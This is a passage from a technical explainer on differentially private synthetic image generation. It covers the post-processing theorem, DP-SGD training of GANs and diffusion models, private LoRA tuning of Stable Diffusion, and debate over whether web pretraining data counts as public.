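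Pooling requires someone to see the raw records, or at least a system that can add them up. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a partial substitute called distributed DP. Each of the 60,000 people could add noise of only 0.55 to a digit image, and a cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation would reveal only the sum. The combined noise in the sum would be 136, giving an error of 0.0023 in the average, the same as with a trusted holder. But noise of 0.55 provides little protection for a single image, so privacy depends on the protocol keeping individual contributions secret. Such systems are currently most practical when the data are already spread across phones or organizations.

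Pooling also requires enough records. If a hospital had 1,000 greyscale scans of 224 by 224 pixels, the noise on their average would be about 1.1 times the full pixel range. For the privacy noise to be no larger than the greatest possible sampling error, the hospital would need about 94 scans for every pixel in a scan, or some 4.7 million scans. If δ is much smaller, it would need even more. *Privacy and Statistical Risk* (2014) proves that a pooled average can then be about as accurate as one without privacy only if the number of records is at least on the order of d²/ε². At ε = 1, that is about 615,000 records for the digits and 2.5 billion for the scans.

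A hospital with 1,000 scans therefore cannot publish a useful average of every pixel at this level of privacy, even though pooling greatly reduces the noise. It can instead measure fewer things about each scan. If it took ten numbers from each scan instead of 50,176 and released the average of each across all scans, the noise on each average would be about 0.015. According to the 2026 survey by Ponomareva and colleagues, noise can also overwhelm the signal when a large model is trained privately, because a gradient has one value for every adjustable number in the model. The designer of a private generator has to choose measurements that are few enough to keep the noise tolerable but detailed enough to produce realistic records.

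## The post-processing rule and the models that inherit the guarantee

A trusted holder has to add noise only when measuring the private records. Anything computed from the noisy measurements keeps the same differential privacy guarantee under the post-processing theorem, as long as the computation does not use the private records again. This applies to a generator, a set of synthetic images or a classifier trained on those images.

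### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private, and f is any function that takes M's output as input and does not otherwise depend on the private data. Then running M and applying f to its output is also (ε, δ)-differentially private.

Assume first that f is deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same result. Take any set S of final results, and let T be the set of all outputs of M that f turns into a member of S. The final result falls in S exactly when M's output falls in T, so the two events have the same probability. The definition of DP applies to every set of outputs, including T, and therefore

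Pr[f(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ = e^ε × Pr[f(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ

This is the definition of DP for the combined procedure.

For example, M might produce a set of synthetic scans, and f might train a classifier on them and apply it to a new scan. Let S be the result "tumour". T then contains every synthetic dataset that would make the classifier report a tumour. The proof only requires that this set exists, even though nobody could list all its members. If M has a 2 percent chance of producing one of these datasets without Mr. X's scan, then with his scan the chance is at most 5.4 percent at ε = 1, ignoring δ. The same limit applies to the chance that the classifier reports a tumour.

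Training a classifier usually involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. We can make all these choices in advance by drawing a single value r. Once r is fixed, training is a deterministic function f_r, and the inequality above holds for it. The randomized function is a mixture of these deterministic ones, so its probability of landing in S is the average of theirs, weighted by how likely each r is. Averaging both sides of the inequality gives the same ε, and the same δ because the weights add up to 1. *Lecture 5* (Smith, 2023), from a course on privacy in statistics, gets the same result by treating r as part of M's output.

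The averaging works only if each r is equally likely under D and D′. *A quick observation on the provenance of randomness in privacy* makes this point about a related principle, that choosing randomly between two private algorithms preserves privacy. Suppose one program always prints 0 and another always prints 1. Each is perfectly private, but if a hospital runs the second when Mr. X has the sickle cell trait and the first when he doesn't, the printed digit reveals whether he has it.

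### From private images to predictions

Suppose the hospital builds a generator from its private images, draws synthetic images from it, trains a classifier on those and uses the classifier to make predictions. Only building the generator involves the private images, so that step uses all of ε.

Software creates a synthetic image by feeding random numbers into the generator. The generator's weights are already a DP output, and the random numbers don't depend on any patient's data. Training the classifier uses the synthetic images, their labels and more random numbers. The training program may go through the synthetic images hundreds of times without adding to the privacy loss, as repeated passes over real scans would. To make a prediction, the classifier combines its weights with a new scan. By the theorem, the synthetic images, the classifier and its predictions all have the generator's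 ε and δ with respect to the hospital's original images.

Smith describes what such a guarantee means for a patient, Alice, when δ = 0. After seeing an output, an attacker assigns a probability to any statement about the data. That probability can differ by a factor of at most e^(2ε), or about 2.7 at ε = 0.5, from the one he would have assigned after seeing the same output if a default value had replaced Alice's record. This limit holds whatever he knew beforehand, and whether he has the generator, the classifier or only the classifier's answers.

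The guarantee covers only the dataset that the hospital used to build the generator. If a new patient submits a scan to the classifier, the answer may reveal something about that scan, and the guarantee doesn't limit how much. If the hospital started from a generator that someone else had trained on public images, the guarantee doesn't protect the people in those images either. It also doesn't protect anyone whose real scans a researcher mixes with the synthetic ones before training.

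### Unlimited samples and models

If the generator itself satisfies DP, the hospital could publish its weights, and anyone could use them to generate a million images. Releasing images instead cannot reveal more than releasing the weights would, so the number of samples does not affect the guarantee. Extra samples have limited value, though, because a classifier trained on any number of synthetic images still learns the generator's version of the data, including any errors caused by the noise.

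People can also look at the synthetic images. When engineers train a model directly on private data, they cannot inspect the data to find faults, remove bad examples or add labels, and even simple counts need noise. Ponomareva and colleagues see avoiding these restrictions as a main attraction of DP synthetic data. Under the post-processing theorem, a radiologist who labels synthetic scans counts as another randomized function, so her work preserves the guarantee as long as she relies on general medical knowledge. If she remembers a particular patient's scan from the private collection and uses it to label a similar synthetic scan, she has used the private data again.

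The theorem also lets developers train any number of models on the synthetic scans. Twenty classifiers trained privately on the real scans at ε = 0.5 each would have a total ε of 10 under basic composition, while twenty trained on synthetic scans would add nothing to the generator's ε. Developers can train on the synthetic scans with ordinary software, even when a model is too large to train privately. After generating enough images, the hospital can delete the generator or block access to it, which Ponomareva and colleagues recommend as protection against attacks that query the model.

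### When a later step returns to the private data

Suppose the hospital releases synthetic scans at ε = 1, and a researcher finds that they contain surprisingly few small tumours. She asks how many of the real scans show small tumours. The hospital counts them, adds Laplace noise at ε = 0.5 and sends her the result. The count comes from the private scans, so it is not post-processing, and the two releases have a combined ε of 1.5.

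Composition applies even though the researcher chose her question after seeing the first release. Smith proves this by writing the probability of a pair of outputs as the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. One patient's record can change the first probability by a factor of at most e^1 and the second by at most e^0.5, so it can change their product by at most e^1.5. If the hospital had replied with the exact count, the two releases together would not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε. Comparing several synthetic datasets with the real scans and releasing the best one also uses the private data.

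Privacy losses can also add up across separate datasets. If two hospitals each release synthetic scans at ε = 1, a patient whose records are in both collections has a combined ε of 2. A classifier trained on both releases inherits an ε of 2 for that patient and 1 for patients in only one collection.

Many private algorithms alternate between steps that use the private data and steps that do not. Smith gives the example of k-means, a standard method for sorting points into k groups around k centres. In each round, the algorithm assigns every point to its nearest centre, counts the points in each group and adds up their coordinates. The counts and sums need noise because they depend on private points, but dividing a noisy sum by a noisy count to get the new centre causes no further privacy loss. Six rounds produce twelve noisy releases, each with a twelfth of the total ε. Smith ran this on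 2,000 points with three groups and ε = 0.5. The noise on each count had a scale of 48, yet the centres ended up in essentially the same places as without noise.

### Free and paid steps in DP-GENG

*DP-GENG* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a larger example. It is a method for dataset distillation, which replaces a large dataset with a few artificial images designed to train a classifier nearly as well. In one experiment, it reduced CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, to 50 images per class.

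The method first makes 50,000 synthetic images under DP and picks some of them as starting points for the distilled images. Networks called feature extractors turn each image into a list of numbers, called features, and the method adjusts the distilled images until their average features match noisy averages from the private photographs. The method also uses a classifier, called the expert, to keep each distilled image recognizable as a member of its class, with other synthetic images as references.

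| Step | Images used | Privacy cost (μ) |
|---|---|---|
| Make 50,000 synthetic images | Private | 0.27 |
| Choose the starting images | Synthetic | None |
| Train 20 feature extractors | Synthetic | None |
| Match the average features | Private | 1.48 |
| Train the expert for 100 passes | Synthetic | None |
| Train the expert for 20 more passes | Private | 1.30 |
| Choose reference images | Synthetic | None |

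The privacy losses are measured in Gaussian differential privacy, a version of DP suited to Gaussian noise. A step with privacy loss μ makes detecting one record's presence at least as hard as telling apart two bell curves of standard deviation 1 whose centres are μ apart. The combined loss is the square root of the sum of the squared losses, which is about 2 here and corresponds to ε = 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Converting the three steps that use privacy budget separately at the same δ gives ε values of about 1, 7 and 6, so adding those would have given 14.

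Shi and colleagues trained the feature extractors on synthetic images because training 20 networks privately on the real ones would have used most of the privacy budget. With feature matching alone, a classifier trained on the distilled images was 53.2 percent accurate on real test photographs. Starting from synthetic images raised this to 60.8 percent, and adding the expert raised it to 65.5 percent. The best earlier private distillation method in their comparison reached 53.9 percent at the same ε.

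Post-processing cannot recover information about the private photographs that the synthetic images have lost. DP-GENG could have matched features against the synthetic images without using any more of the privacy budget, but Shi and colleagues got better results by using some of the budget to match against the private ones. They suggest that the distilled images already contained much of the synthetic set's useful information because they were initialized from that set.

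The division of the privacy budget also affects accuracy. Splitting it roughly equally among the three steps that use it gave an accuracy of only 57.2 percent. Shi and colleagues set the share for making synthetic images by checking how closely the results resembled real ones, and the expert's share by checking the expert's accuracy. If either check used the private photographs, the total of ε = 10 doesn't account for that use.

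They also ran a membership inference attack on the distilled images. When set to wrongly flag 0.1 percent of unused photographs, the attack identified 0.14 percent of those in the private dataset, compared with 0.82 percent for a distillation method without DP. The formal guarantee would allow it to identify nearly 14 percent. A stronger attack might come closer to that limit, or the distilled images might reveal less than the guarantee allows.

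### Noisy images follow the same rule

The post-processing theorem applies to any DP output, including images with noise added directly to them. *Differential Privacy in Metric Spaces* (2014) proves that if a method of altering a dataset satisfies DP, so does the answer to any query on the altered data. A classifier trained on noisy scans therefore inherits their guarantee, just as one trained on synthetic scans does. People can also copy, label or denoise the noisy scans without weakening the guarantee.

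Synthetic data is preferable because it is more useful at a given ε, not because models trained on it inherit the privacy guarantee. Adding enough noise to hide a whole image leaves a classifier almost nothing to learn from.

One could also train a generator without DP and add noise to each image it produces. Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues (2025) explain why this works badly in *Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data*. Each released image would use the generator again, and the generator depends on the private data, so the privacy loss would grow with the number of images. It would also be hard to establish how much one record can change an image, and even small changes to an image can ruin its content. They know of no successful use of this approach.

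### Keeping the generator hidden

The post-processing rule guarantees that synthetic data leaks no more than the generator's ε and δ allow, but the data may leak less if outsiders can't see the generator. Pierquin and colleagues studied this effect, called privacy amplification, in linear regression, where they could work out much of the mathematics. Their generator takes a list of d random numbers, called the seed, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results to produce one value. Gaussian noise added to the weights protects the people in the training data.

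They measured privacy loss by Rényi divergence, which describes how much one record can change the distribution of outputs. For releasing all the weights, the loss is

αΔ² / (2σ²)

where Δ is the most that one record can change the weights, σ is the noise on each weight and α controls how much rare outputs count. If the hospital keeps the weights and the seed secret and releases one value, the loss for large d is approximately

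αΔ² / (4dσ²)

This is 1/(2d) of the loss for the weights, or 1/2,000 when d is 1,000. A single record shifts the weights, but after they are multiplied by random numbers, the shift appears only as a slight change in the output's spread. An observer who sees one value can learn very little about that change.

Releasing more values reduces the benefit. For l synthetic records of n values each, the privacy loss is at most about nl/(2(d − n)) times the loss from releasing the weights. For ten records of five values and d = 1,000, this bound is about 2.5 percent of the loss for the weights. These fractions come from a bell-curve approximation that improves as d grows, and Pierquin and colleagues did not prove that the actual loss shrinks at the same rate. Their numerical estimates fell in proportion to 1/d for one value, but only about in proportion to 1/√d for ten values.

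The benefit can disappear if an attacker chooses the seed. Setting the seed's first number to 1 and the others to 0 makes the generator output its first noisy weight. If one person's record affects only that weight, this output reveals as much about the person as all the weights would. A hospital that lets outsiders choose the generator's inputs therefore cannot count on any protection beyond the generator's guarantee.

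The same researchers later proved that even an unlimited number of records from a linear generator may not reveal its weights (Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues, 2026, *Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release*). When each record is a single value, an observer can learn exactly how widely the values vary. This gives the length of the weight vector but not its direction, and many different vectors have the same length.

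How much this helps depends on the size of the weights. Let R be the greatest possible length of the list before noise, measured in units of σ. When one record has only a small effect on the weights, the loss from unlimited records is at most about

2R² / (2R² + d − 1)

of the loss from releasing the weights. For d = 101, this is 2 percent when R is 1 and 67 percent when R is 10. Without a limit on R there is no improvement in the worst case, because the length of a very long list can reveal almost the whole of a change to it. The hospital can impose a limit by shrinking any list that is too long before adding noise. Pierquin and colleagues also proved a bound for records with larger effects, but they do not expect it to be tight.

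They looked for the same pattern in small neural networks called variational autoencoders, training thousands of them with DP-SGD on two datasets chosen to make one record as easy to detect as possible. They then tested how well an attacker could tell from the synthetic records which dataset a network was trained on. The attacker's success levelled off as the number of synthetic records grew, and it was lower for networks with longer seeds. However, the networks could produce only eight kinds of record, and the experiment tested only one attack, so it doesn't rule out stronger ones. The proofs cover only linear generators with noise added to the weights after training. A hospital that trains an image generator with DP-SGD and keeps the generator secret should therefore still report the generator's ε for the images it releases.

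## Training an image generator with noisy gradients

Most private image generators are neural networks trained with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Training uses the original images but adds noise to each update to the network's weights. The trained weights and any images the network produces are therefore differentially private.

### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights in many small steps. At each step, the program picks a batch of images and computes a gradient for each one. The gradient is a list with one number per weight, showing how quickly the network's error on that image would change as the weight increased. The program averages the gradients and moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. Nothing limits the size of a gradient, so one unusual image can have a very large effect on the average.

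DP-SGD sets that limit and hides what remains:

1. Pick a batch by including each image independently with a small probability q.
2. Compute the gradient of each image separately.
3. Clip the gradients: shrink any gradient longer than a chosen length C to length C, keeping its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum.
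5. Divide by the expected batch size B, multiply by a small learning rate η and subtract the result from the weights.
6. Add the step's privacy loss to the running total.

In the notation of De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, the new weights are

w − η × (1/B) × (Σ clip(gᵢ) + σCξ)

where gᵢ is the gradient of image i and ξ is a list of independent draws from the standard bell curve.

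Take a network with two weights, a batch of three images, and C = 1, σ = 1 and η = 0.1.

| Image | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 2 | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, −0.4) |
| 3 | (−1.2, 1.6) | 2 | (−0.6, 0.8) |

The clipped gradients add up to (0.3, 1.2). If the noise is (0.5, −0.9), the noisy sum is (0.8, 0.3), and the two weights fall by about 0.027 and 0.010, instead of 0.010 and 0.040 without noise. The noise has to hide the effect of adding or removing any one image, which changes the sum by a vector of length at most 1, however unusual the image. In a batch of 3,000 images with the same mix of gradients, the sum would be (300, 1,200), and the same noise would change it by less than 0.2 percent.

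Dividing the noisy sum of gradients can also leak information. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard privacy analysis covers only the sum, but much of the software then divides it by the actual batch size or by a figure calculated from the size of the dataset. One extra person can change the divisor, and with it the noise level on every weight. An observer who sees millions of weights can measure that noise level very precisely, so the leak grows with the size of the network. On small test datasets, four published implementations, two of them for image generators, leaked more than the standard analysis allows. Dividing by a fixed number chosen without looking at the data avoids the problem, because it is post-processing.

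### Adding up the privacy loss

A program called a privacy accountant calculates the total privacy loss from the noise level σ, the sampling probability q and the number of steps. In *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images*, Ghalebikesabi, Berrada and colleagues (2023) trained a generator on the 60,000 MNIST digits in 4,000 steps, with about 4,096 images per batch and σ = 2.852. The total privacy loss was ε = 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

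Most of the reduction in ε comes from random sampling. If every step had used all 60,000 images with the same noise, the rule for combining Gaussian losses would give an ε of about 340. With sampling, each image is used in about 7 percent of the steps, and an attacker doesn't know which ones.

The accountant's privacy bound holds even if an attacker sees the weights after every step, so a developer can average the weights from different steps without increasing ε. This often improves the result. The reported ε may leave out trial runs, though. De and colleagues state that they did not count the privacy loss from the runs they used to choose settings such as the learning rate and noise level, so their ε covers only the final run.

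### Generative adversarial networks

Early private image generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives real and generated images and learns to tell them apart, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, only the generator is needed.

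Only the discriminator handles real images, so the usual approach is to apply DP-SGD only to the discriminator. The generator learns from random numbers and the discriminator's responses. The DP guarantee already covers those responses, so training the generator is post-processing.

A method called GS-WGAN instead trains the discriminator without noise and keeps it secret. It adds noise to the gradient that the discriminator passes to the generator. This gradient has one number for each pixel of the generated image instead of one for each weight. The training objective also keeps the length of these gradients close to 1, so clipping removes little.

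*DPAF* (Lin, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) adds noise in the middle of the discriminator. The first layers extract features from each image, and the method sums these features across the batch and adds noise to the sum. The later layers receive only this differentially private sum, so they can train normally, which leaves a shorter gradient for DP-SGD to clip and noise. On celebrity faces at ε = 1, Lin and colleagues report a 14.57 percent improvement in gender classification over the best earlier method.

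GANs are unstable even without privacy. The generator may produce only a few kinds of image, and noise in the discriminator makes this more likely. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, taking many discriminator steps for each generator step, in some cases more than 50, corrects much of the imbalance between the two networks. But most newer work uses diffusion models, which have no second network to balance.

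### Diffusion models

A diffusion model produces an image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. To train one, the program takes a real image x₀, picks a noise level t at random and mixes the image with Gaussian noise e:

x_t = √a_t × x₀ + √(1 − a_t) × e

The number a_t falls from nearly 1 at the lowest noise level to nearly 0 at the highest. The network receives the mixture and the value of t, and learns to predict the noise e. Its error is the squared difference between its prediction and e. To make a new image, the program starts with random noise. It uses the network to predict the noise in the image, removes part of the predicted noise, and repeats, often over 1,000 noise levels.

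Diffusion training adds noise to images to teach the network, but this noise does not by itself make the finished model private, as the copied medical scans showed. A private diffusion model also needs the noise that DP-SGD adds to gradients. A method called dp-promise reduces the need for gradient noise by counting the image noise toward privacy. It trains without gradient noise on images at the highest noise levels, which are already heavily obscured, and uses DP-SGD only for the clearer images.

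### More weights bring more noise

The dimension problem from noising whole images returns here, with weights in place of pixels. DP-SGD adds noise of σC to the total for every weight, so with p trained weights the noise has an overall length of about

σC√p

The MNIST generator had 4.2 million weights, which gives a noise length of about 5,800 × C. The 4,096 clipped gradients in a batch could add up to at most 4,096 × C, even if they all pointed in the same direction, so the noise was longer than their sum at every step.

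Training can still succeed because the noise is spread over millions of directions. Along any one direction, it is only about 2.85 × C, far less than the sum of the gradients from thousands of images when they point the same way. In the other directions, the noise moves the weights at random, and these movements partly cancel over many steps.

A larger network can be worth the extra noise it incurs in DP-SGD, but less so as the privacy guarantee gets stronger. De and colleagues tested many researchers' conclusion that large networks were unsuitable for DP-SGD by training classifiers on the CIFAR-10 photographs without any public images. At ε = 8, a 40-layer network was 81.4 percent accurate and a 16-layer one 79.5 percent. At ε = 1, the smaller network was slightly ahead, with 56.8 percent against 56.4.

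Diffusion models are harder to train privately than classifiers because they have to produce a whole image instead of one label, and they need more training steps. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues compare two standard non-private models trained on CIFAR-10, a diffusion model that took 800,000 steps and a classifier that took fewer than 80,000.

### Getting more out of each step

Larger batches help because the noise in the average gradient falls in proportion to the batch size. Increasing the batch from 256 to 4,096 images raised the accuracy of one of De and colleagues' classifiers from 66.3 to 70.0 percent at the same ε. Larger batches also require more computation. Each image takes part in a larger share of the steps, so the developer has to take fewer steps or add more noise.

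Another remedy makes each image's gradient less random. In diffusion training, the gradient depends on a randomly drawn noise level. The program can instead compute gradients for the same image at several noise levels, average them and then clip the average. The image's contribution still has a length of at most C, so the extra computation doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues used 128 versions of each image, varying the noise level and cropping or mirroring the image. Averaging over 16 cropped and mirrored versions of each image raised the accuracy of De and colleagues' classifier from 71.2 to 78.4 percent.

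The network also learns more from some noise levels than from others. A network already trained on ordinary photographs can remove light noise from almost any picture. Removing medium noise requires learning what the private images contain, and Ghalebikesabi and colleagues concentrated their training on those levels. On MNIST, where the network had no earlier training, this raised the accuracy of a classifier trained on the synthetic digits from 98.2 to 98.6 percent.

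### The turn to pretrained diffusion models

The biggest gains came from public pretraining. A developer first trains the generator without noise on images treated as non-sensitive, then fine-tunes it on the private images with DP-SGD. Pretraining uses none of the privacy budget, and fine-tuning needs fewer noisy steps because the network has already learned edges, textures and shapes.

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues showed how much difference this makes for diffusion models. They pretrained a network with 80 million weights for 200,000 steps on ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes, with the images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. They then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 at ε = 10.

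Researchers often score generated images by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated images is from the real set. Lower scores mean a closer match. A diffusion model trained privately on CIFAR-10 from scratch had scored 97.7, and its images showed no recognizable objects. The best earlier method, which also used ImageNet, had scored 26.8. The new model scored 9.8, and concentrating on medium noise levels had lowered its score from 11.6. Even at ε = 1, it scored below 26.8. To check that the model wasn't just reproducing ImageNet, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from ImageNet images. It classified 92 percent of the synthetic images as CIFAR-10.

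They also report that classifiers trained on the synthetic images reached 88.0 percent accuracy on real ones, up from 51.0 percent for the earlier method. Only part of that rise comes from better images. A single classifier trained on 50,000 synthetic images reached 72.9 percent, which is the fairest figure to compare with 51.0. Generating a million images raised accuracy to 86.0 percent, while pretraining the classifier on ImageNet raised it to 86.6 percent with the original 50,000. The 88.0 percent figure combines the predictions of five classifiers. All these additions are post-processing and don't weaken the privacy guarantee.

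Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, was a harder test than CIFAR-10, which contains everyday objects much like ImageNet's. Starting from the same pretrained network, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues fine-tuned on 302,436 images from three of the hospitals for just 200 steps, in batches of 16,384. A classifier trained on the synthetic tissue images detected tumours in images from another hospital with 91.1 percent accuracy, compared with 96.5 percent for the best non-private classifier trained on real images. They reduced the tissue images from 96 by 96 to 32 by 32 pixels, so the result doesn't show that the method can reproduce fine detail.

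Pretraining works better when the public images resemble the private ones. PrivImage uses a little of the privacy budget on a noisy query to find which kinds of public image are closest to the private collection, then pretrains only on those. This also allows a smaller network. Where no suitable public images exist, DP-RandP pretrains on images made by random processes.

### Tuning a small part of a large model

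Publicly available generators such as Stable Diffusion have about a billion weights. Fine-tuning all of them with DP-SGD takes a lot of compute and adds noise to every weight's gradient, so developers try to train fewer.

In a latent diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion, an encoder network compresses each image into a shorter list of numbers, the diffusion model adds and removes noise in that compressed form, and a decoder turns the result back into an image. The encoder and decoder are trained on public data and stay fixed, so only the diffusion model needs private training. DP-LDM uses this approach and also freezes about 90 percent of the diffusion model. It trains mainly the attention layers, which relate parts of the image to one another and to a text description.

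Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number further. It leaves a matrix W of existing weights unchanged and adds a correction to it:

W′ = W + AB

If W is a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, A can be 1,000 × 4 and B can be 4 × 1,000. Training then adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of a million, and the length of the noise vector falls by a factor of about 11 for the same σ and C.

Even fine-tuning with LoRA can fail. In *DP-SAPF*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LoRA to all the attention layers of Stable Diffusion at ε = 10, using CIFAR-10 as the private data. The model collapsed, and a classifier trained on its images was 13.3 percent accurate, compared with 10 percent for random guessing. Accuracy rose to 69.7 percent when they left the model's middle block untouched. The gradients in that block were small compared with the noise, so its updates were mostly random.

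Their method, DP-SAPF, published in May 2026, avoids such parts automatically. For each matrix in the attention layers, it averages the gradient over all the private images and adds noise. It then applies LoRA only to the matrices with the largest noisy gradients. In a test on faces, this selection used 0.17 percent of the privacy budget at ε = 10. Selecting anywhere from 20 to 50 percent of the matrices worked about equally well, but quality fell sharply at 70 percent.

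The table gives the accuracy of classifiers trained on images from one version of Stable Diffusion and tested on real images. OCTMNIST contains retinal scans in four classes. CelebA contains celebrity faces, which the classifier sorts by gender.

| Private data | Model before tuning | DP-SAPF, ε = 1 | DP-SAPF, ε = 10 | Tuning without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62.6% | 73.1% | 74.6% | 76.9% |
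| OCTMNIST | 25.0% | 44.6% | 46.2% | 50.3% |
| CelebA | 89.6% | 84.2% | 90.2% | 93.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 61.1% | 72.5% | 79.9% | 81.2% |

At ε = 10, DP-SAPF beat LoRA on all the attention layers by an average of about 31 percentage points, and its FID was 83 percent lower. This gap overstates DP-SAPF's advantage because LoRA had collapsed in that setup. When Gong and colleagues applied LoRA only to a hand-picked set of matrices, it reached 72.0 percent on CIFAR-10 and 85.8 percent on CelebA, within 5 points of DP-SAPF. But picking those matrices takes repeated trials on the private data, which also use privacy budget.

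Removing the noise used at ε = 10 would add only 1 to 4 points of accuracy, so noise is not the main obstacle in these results. For the retinal scans, even tuning without noise gave only 50.3 percent accuracy, which Gong and colleagues attribute to the mismatch between the scans and the public model's training images. For the celebrity faces, accuracy was already 89.6 percent without tuning. Tuning at ε = 1 made the images look much more like the private collection, lowering the FID from 110.0 to 25.0, but reduced the classifier's accuracy by 5 points.

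### Training without public images

A hospital may have no suitable public images, or may not want to rely on them. DP-FETA is designed for this situation and first trains a diffusion model on noisy averages of the private images. Its January 2026 successor, FETA-Pro, adds a training stage between the averages and the real images, because an average of very different pictures is too blurred for the model to learn much from it.

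The new stage uses what *From Easy to Hard* calls frequency features, which describe textures and edges. The program multiplies the pixels of an image by a random pattern of numbers, adds up the results and takes the sine and cosine of the total. It repeats this with many patterns. After scaling, each image's feature vector always has length 1, so no image needs clipping. The program averages the features over the whole dataset and adds noise once.

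A small generator then learns to produce images with the same average features. The diffusion model trains first on the noisy average images, then on the small generator's images, and finally on the real images with DP-SGD. This order worked better than learning both kinds of feature at once.

| Private data | FID, ε = 1 | Accuracy, ε = 1 | FID, ε = 10 | Accuracy, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8.0 | 97.3% | 2.5 | 98.6% |
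| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 27.8 | 83.4% | 11.6 | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 120.4 | 37.9% | 69.0 | 47.0% |
| CelebA | 48.0 | 90.0% | 20.0 | 95.2% |
| Camelyon17 | 31.0 | 84.0% | 20.3 | 84.3% |

At ε = 1, FETA-Pro's FID was on average 25.7 percent lower than DP-FETA's, and classifiers trained on FETA-Pro's images were 4.1 percentage points more accurate. The extra stage added 0.3 percent to the training time.

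Ponomareva and colleagues consider it largely impractical to get high utility from private images alone under strong DP. FETA-Pro's results on CIFAR-10 support them, but its results on digits and tissue suggest that whether they are right depends on how varied the images are. The FETA-Pro paper also compared its method with a generator pretrained on ImageNet, again at ε = 1. Pretraining reduced the FID on faces from 48.0 to 17.2. On handwritten digits, which look little like photographs, the pretrained generator's images gave 94.5 percent accuracy, below FETA-Pro's 97.3 percent. Combining the two approaches brought no consistent gain over pretraining alone.

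### Sampling privately instead of training

*Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (Cheng, Kim and Park, October 2026) describes a method that trains no network on the private images. It relies on the fact that a diffusion model's best guess at the clean image behind a noisy one is an average of the real images, weighted toward those closest to the noisy one. The method computes a version of this average directly at each sampling step and clips every image's contribution. Diffusion sampling often adds fresh Gaussian noise at each step anyway, and here that noise also hides the individual images.

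The privacy loss per step rises as the noise level falls, so it is highest in the last steps. By then the main content of the image has formed, and a public diffusion model can finish it as post-processing. However, every new image uses the private data again, so the total ε grows with each one. Cheng and colleagues slow this growth by using a small random subset of the private images for each synthetic image.

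*Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models*, another October 2026 paper, uses PAC privacy instead of DP. PAC privacy limits how well an attacker can reconstruct data drawn from a particular distribution, while DP's guarantee covers every possible dataset. A classifier trained on the generated images would not inherit a DP guarantee.

### Whether web images count as public

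The strongest results depend on public pretraining, but the privacy guarantee doesn't cover the people in the pretraining data. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) argue in *Position* that developers should not call a model privacy-preserving if it may have memorized personal data from the web. In their main example, the language model GPT-2 can complete the phone number of a man they call Peter W. because he once included it in a report to the government. If a company fine-tuned GPT-2 on private messages at ε = 0.1, the guarantee for those messages would be correct, but the model could still reveal his number.

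People also appear in web data without having put anything there. GPT-2's training text included a transcript of a private online conversation whose participants probably did not know anyone had recorded it. Photographs raise the same problem, since someone who posts a picture for friends has not agreed to every later use of it.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model can do harm even if it only repeats what others have published, because it can spread the information far beyond its original setting. A person does similar harm by collecting scattered details about someone and posting them together. Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that developers can resolve the issue just by explaining the guarantee better, because people already find DP hard to understand when it covers all the data.

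Even a clear explanation would not protect the people in the pretraining data. Some researchers who rely on pretraining accept this concern. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) recommends building more carefully selected public datasets. *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data* (2024) proposes applying DP during pretraining too, leaving only a small amount of public data unprotected.

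Tramèr and colleagues also question how much these models learn from the private data. Every class in CIFAR-10 also appears in ImageNet. When De and colleagues pretrained a classifier on ImageNet, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 rose from 56.8 to 94.7 percent. But CLIP, a model trained on 400 million web images, reaches 96.2 percent without using CIFAR-10's training images, which amounts to ε = 0. High scores on such tests may therefore be weak evidence of how well these models would do on private data that is rare on the web. The same doubt applies to CelebA, where Stable Diffusion did nearly as well before tuning as after.

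Medical images are a better test, but the evidence is mixed. In a later version of their paper, Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which privately fine-tuned classifiers came close to the best non-private results on chest X-rays. They note that the work included no classifier trained from scratch, so it can't show how much pretraining contributed. Gong and colleagues' results separate the effect of pretraining from that of the private images. With Stable Diffusion, private tuning at ε = 10 added 19 percentage points to classifier accuracy on lymph-node tissue and 21 on retinal scans, so most of what the classifiers learned beyond guessing came from the private images. Accuracy on the retinal scans was only 46.2 percent, however.

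Their last objection is that the best pretrained models are so large that people must send private data to a cloud service to use them. This matters less for synthetic images, because the recipients need only the images. The data holder may not need the cloud either. Gong and colleagues selected the matrices and tuned Stable Diffusion on CIFAR-10 in about four hours with at most 26 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a hospital could provide on site.

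## Steering a public generator with noisy votes

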